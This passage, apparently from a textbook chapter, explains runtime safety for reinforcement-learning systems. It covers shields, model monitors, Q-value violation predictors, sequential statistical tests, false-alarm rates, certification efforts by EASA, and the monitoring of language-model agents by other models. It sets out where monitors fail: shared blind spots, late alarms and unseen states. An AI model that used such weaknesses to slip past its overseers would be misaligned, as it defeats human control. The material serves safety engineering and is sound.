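A shield checks each action the policy selects and blocks those that a prior analysis found unsafe. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. Unlike Simplex, a shield leaves the policy in control and only removes some of its available actions.

For the robot at the gate, the engineer sets a limit of 0.005 on the crash probability. For each action, she asks how likely a crash is if the robot takes that action now and the safest ones ever after. The safest policy is "slow", which has a crash probability of 0.00111 from Start. The two results are

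fast: 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.00111 = 0.0100

slow: 0.001 + 0.099 × 0.00111 = 0.0011

The shield permits "slow" and blocks "fast", because even one fast attempt exceeds the limit. It does this whether the policy is a table or a network, and regardless of why the policy proposed "fast". With a crash penalty of 10, the learner still ranks "fast" above "slow", but the robot goes slow.

Assuming safe behaviour afterwards can also make a shield too permissive. If the limit were 0.0101, the shield would permit "fast", since its risk is 0.0100. It would permit "fast" again at each later attempt, but a robot that always goes fast has a crash probability of 0.0104, which exceeds the limit even though every decision passed the check. To prevent this, the engineer has to check the shielded policy as a whole or track how much of the permitted risk earlier decisions have used.

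A limit can also block every action. With a limit of 0.001, the shield allows neither action at Gate. In 2020, Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed a relative rule that permits an action if its risk is at most a chosen multiple of the lowest available risk. With a multiple of five, the robot may take actions with a risk of up to 0.0055, so the shield again blocks "fast". This rule always allows at least one action, even when that action is dangerous.

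To build the shield, a model checker computes the lowest achievable risk for every state-action pair in a finite model. The shield stores these values in a table. The model can be much smaller than the problem the policy solves. For example, a robot's policy network may take camera images as input, which are too numerous to list, while the shield's model contains only the positions of the robot and the nearest person. If each has 100 possible positions, the model has 10,000 states.

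The shield therefore inherits any error in its model, such as the missing wet floor. It also requires the robot's current state, which is one of 10,000 in the model. If a second neural network identifies that state from the camera image, a mistake can make the shield look up the wrong row.

### When the model no longer fits

One response to an incomplete model is to monitor the model as well as the policy. Fulton and Platzer do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* with a method called Justified Speculative Control. It starts from a proof in KeYmaera X, a successor to the theorem prover that Jeannin and colleagues used for ACAS X. The proof shows that every action a controller permits is safe as long as the environment follows given equations of motion. The controller permits several actions in each state, and the learner looks for the best of them.

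The ModelPlex tool derives two monitors from the proof. The controller monitor tests whether an action is permitted, and the model monitor compares the latest step with the equations. For example, a car that travels at 2 metres per second and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for half a second should end up 1.125 metres further on, travelling at 2.5 metres per second. If the sensors report only 2.2 metres per second, perhaps because the wheels are slipping on a wet road, the model monitor returns "false".

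At each step, the program first checks the model monitor. If the last step fitted the equations, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. Otherwise, it may choose any action, because the safety proof assumed the equations and can't be used to tell safe actions from unsafe ones when they don't hold. A Simplex fallback has the same problem because its braking distance also comes from a model. On ice, the verified controller may brake as designed and still hit the wall.

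Fulton and Platzer prove that the learner never violates the safety property as long as the model monitor never returns "false". The result holds during and after training, for any learning algorithm, whether it uses a table or a network. It assumes that the learner observes the full state and that learning stops if no permitted action is left. The model monitor detects a deviation from the model only after it has happened, so it can't warn the learner before a first step onto ice, for example.

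The proof doesn't cover steps that don't fit the equations, so Fulton and Platzer use a heuristic for them. They turn the yes-or-no monitor into a number that measures how far the observation is from the model, and reward the learner for reducing it. This should lead the system back to conditions where the proof applies. In a simple model of adaptive cruise control, the learner reached fewer unsafe states with this reward. Where the model was accurate, restricting the learner to permitted actions also helped it find safe policies sooner. Fulton and Platzer call these experiments preliminary but promising.

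### Predicting violations from Q-values

Many policies have no verified model to compare with. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a monitor from examples. The monitor needs only the Q-values that the network computes at each step, not the network's weights or training data.

One monitoring method first runs the finished policy many times from different starting states and labels each episode as safe or unsafe. It then divides every Q-value by a constant d, rounds up, and merges states whose rounded values match. With d = 1, a state with Q-values of −2.10 and −1.34 for its two actions becomes (−2, −1), and so does a state with −2.45 and −1.60. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, this reduced 424,962 states to 1,659. Each episode becomes a list of ones and zeros that records which merged states it has visited so far. A random forest, which is a set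 of decision trees each trained on a different random sample, learns from these lists to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a violation.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on DQN agents in three simulated tasks:

| Task | What counts as a violation | Training episodes | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | The cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre | 2,200 | 215 (9.8%) |
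| Car in a valley | The car crosses the left border | 2,200 | 279 (12.7%) |
| Motorway driving | The car hits another vehicle | 4,000 | 222 (5.6%) |

The monitor reportedly predicted violations accurately about halfway through an episode, with few false alarms. Motorway episodes last at most 30 steps, so a prediction halfway through a full-length episode leaves about 15 steps to react. Whether this is enough depends on the fallback.

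The timing also depends on which part of the estimate's uncertainty interval the monitor compares with the threshold. Because the trees' predictions differ, SMARLA computes an interval around their average. With 100 trees, an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval is 0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.3/√100, or 0.39 to 0.51. If the threshold is 0.5, a monitor that uses the upper end of the interval raises an alarm now, while one that uses the average or the lower end does not. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose the upper end in all three tasks because it gives the earliest warning, although it also causes more false alarms. The interval measures only how precisely the trees' average is known. With 10,000 trees it would be a tenth as wide, even with no additional data.

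During use, an episode may contain merged states that never occurred in the training episodes. The monitor can then stop the system or ignore those states. Zolfagharian and colleagues ignored them because they were few and the predictions were still correct. Ignoring them is reasonable in the simulator that supplied the training data, but on a real road, an unseen combination of Q-values may be the best available sign that something is wrong.

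The method also needs examples of failure. If a policy collides once in every 10,000 episodes, an engineer would need about 2.2 million episodes to collect 222 collisions. Only a simulator could provide that many, so the monitor would learn from simulated collisions.

### Performance over many runs

Some faults appear only in the statistics. As the gate wears, the robot's crash rate rises even though its inputs and actions stay the same. An engineer can test the log for this rise, but an ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm keeps that chance only if she runs it once. If she runs it ten times at even intervals as the log grows, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 20%, and it approaches 100% if she keeps testing forever.

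Anytime-valid methods let her look after every run. One of them works like a bet against the claim that the crash probability is at most 0.005. She starts with a capital of 1. Each crash multiplies it by 0.02/0.005 = 4, and each run without a crash multiplies it by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985. The 0.02 is the crash probability she would most like to detect. If the true probability is exactly 0.005, the average multiplier is

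0.005 × 4 + 0.995 × (0.98/0.995) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1

If the true probability is lower, she loses on average. Her capital is then a supermartingale, like the numbers in the certificates for finite models, so if she raises the alarm when it reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm over the robot's whole lifetime is at most 5%. This holds even if the runs are dependent, as long as the crash probability in each run, given everything that happened before, stays within the limit.

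If the crash probability is 0.02 from the beginning, the capital reaches 20 after an average of slightly under 300 runs and five or six crashes. Smaller breaches take far longer to detect. The worn gate raised the crash probability only to 0.0055 per run. Even with a bet tuned to this value, the engineer would need about 120,000 runs and nearly 700 crashes to detect this. Counting near misses as well gives her more data, but she then has to show that they predict crashes.

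After a long good record, the bet is slow to detect a rise in the crash probability. After 1,000 runs at the original probability of 0.0011, the capital has typically fallen to about a millionth, and detecting a rise to 0.02 then takes over 1,300 runs. A common remedy is to reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The lifetime guarantee no longer applies, but with a threshold of 10,000, a false alarm still takes at least 10,000 runs on average. A robot with a crash probability of 0.02 reaches that threshold after about 700 runs.

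### How many alarms are real?

False alarms are also a problem for monitors that watch single episodes, because hazards are rare. Take a monitor that detects 99% of hazardous episodes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. How often its alarms are real depends on how common the hazard is:

| Hazardous episodes | Real alarms per million episodes | False alarms per million episodes | Share of alarms that are real |
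|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 18 | 54,945 | 9,445 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 0.98% |

At the hazard rate in SMARLA's motorway data (first row), such a monitor would look excellent. When only one episode in 10,000 is hazardous, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Reducing false alarms to one in 10,000 episodes would make about half of the alarms real. That target is demanding because a monitor that makes 1,000 checks per episode could raise only about one false alarm in ten million checks.

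A false alarm can cause harm if the intervention is itself risky. In the last row, the monitor intervenes 10,098 times to prevent at most 99 accidents. If stopping suddenly causes an accident 2% of the time, for example because the car behind can't brake in time, the interventions cause about 202 accidents. The monitor reduces the number of accidents only if fewer than about 1% of interventions cause one.

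People also stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough alone. False alarms are less disruptive when the first response is mild. The robot could slow down at a low threshold and stop only at a high one.

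### Shared blind spots and missing fallbacks

A second monitor can reduce false alarms. If both monitors have the error rates above and their errors are independent, intervening only when both raise an alarm cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01%, while detection falls only to 98%. About half of the alarms are then real. If the system intervenes when either monitor raises an alarm, it misses only one hazard in 10,000. But if both monitors miss the same 1% of hazards, the second does not improve detection.

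Monitors often miss the same cases because they rely on the same sensors, training data or model. An ensemble of networks trained on dry floors may agree on "fast" when the floor is wet. SMARLA's monitor can't distinguish two states with the same Q-values, however different they look to an observer. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high as the ring attack developed, so a monitor that waited for that estimate to fall would have raised the alarm too late.

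A moisture sensor is a better complement to a camera than a second camera, because it fails for different reasons. The engineer can test for shared failures by running both monitors on the same hazardous episodes and counting the episodes that both miss. If the count is well above what she would expect from independent failures, she can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both will miss a hazard. The test covers only the hazards she thought to include, so it may not reveal every shared failure.

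Even a perfect alarm is of little use without a safe alternative. The robot can stop in front of the gate, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and withholding a drug from a patient with sepsis may be as dangerous as giving too much. In such systems the fallback is often a person, who needs time to react. If a pilot has a one in six chance of reacting each second, as von Essen and Giannakopoulou assumed, there is a 16% chance that she still hasn't reacted ten seconds after an alarm. A ten-second warning would then be too late at least that often, because the manoeuvre also takes time.

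Interventions also change which states the policy encounters. If a fallback brakes hard before a bend and then hands back control, the network may have to control an almost stationary vehicle in a place where the vehicle was always moving during training. Engineers therefore need to test the policy, monitor and fallback together, over many handovers.

### What assessors ask for

In aviation, most of the rules that would apply to a learned policy are still proposals. The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. It amends the basic EU regulation on aviation safety, but EASA is still drafting the detailed requirements.

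EASA published its first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. It describes the draft as a set of detailed specifications for the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning in systems that assist people or work with them. Reinforcement learning is to follow. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period ended in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

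EASA also publishes non-binding concept papers that show applicants what to expect. The second issue, from March 2024, covered AI that assists or cooperates with people. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third, Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments were due by 12 August, and EASA still listed the draft as a proposal in September.

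The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the draft's opening chapters. The draft requires applicants to define the conditions in which a learning system may operate and provide evidence that it works within them, because there are too many possible inputs to check every behaviour. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs is one way to detect when the system leaves those conditions. For advanced automation, the draft also introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the supervision a person would otherwise do. This system resembles the monitor in a Simplex architecture, and its independence matters for the reasons given above.

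EASA's conference paper lists questions that authorities can ask applicants, including how the operator will detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment, and whether people can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal situations. For AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on unchecked output, the tool should need qualification that matches the risk. A shield rests on similar reasoning, since the component that checks the network has to be proven correct instead of the network itself.

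Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that its framework initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and restricts continued learning in service. The second restriction prevents a policy from changing after it has been checked. Zolfagharian and colleagues cite the automotive standards ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448 as recommending run-time monitoring, although neither explicitly covers reinforcement learning.

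Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, of Delft University of Technology, argue that existing aviation rules offer no adequate way to show that a reinforcement learner complies, and that air transport therefore has no legal framework for deploying one safely. They propose new certification requirements designed for reinforcement learning. Imrie and colleagues developed their vehicle example to demonstrate AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS. AMLAS is a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, in stages that run from the safety requirements to deployment. It was written for supervised learning, so AMLAS-RL repeats the stages as the learner and its environment change. The European space sector's handbook on machine learning uses the term "safety cage" for conventional software that surrounds a learned component and keeps its outputs within safe limits. The handbook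 is guidance for engineers and does not certify any particular system.

Documented uses are more modest than these plans. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expects the first approvals to go to systems that warn of runway overruns and detect other traffic. These systems inform the crew but do not fly the aircraft. In Britain, the project described in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* trained an agent to manage aircraft in a simulated copy of London's en-route airspace, built with data from over 20 million flights. The project has also evaluated its agents in this copy, so the evidence comes from simulation rather than live traffic.

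Outside aviation, DeepMind reported in 2018 that a learned controller was running the cooling of several Google data centres. The controller discarded actions with high estimated uncertainty, and both it and the local control system checked the remaining actions against limits set by the operators. The operators could switch the cooling back to conventional rules at any time. This setup combines several of the monitors described above, and the industry already had a safe fallback.

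### Language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that act as agents, for example by writing and running programs. The state of such an agent includes all the text so far, including instructions and tool results. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of only 1,000 tokens, and nobody has a small model of the consequences of the agent's actions from which to compute a complete shield. In 2026, developers therefore limit what the agents can access, require human approval for some actions, and use other language models to read the agents' output and flag suspicious steps. The monitoring model often comes from the same developer and was trained on similar data, so it may miss the same problems as the agent.
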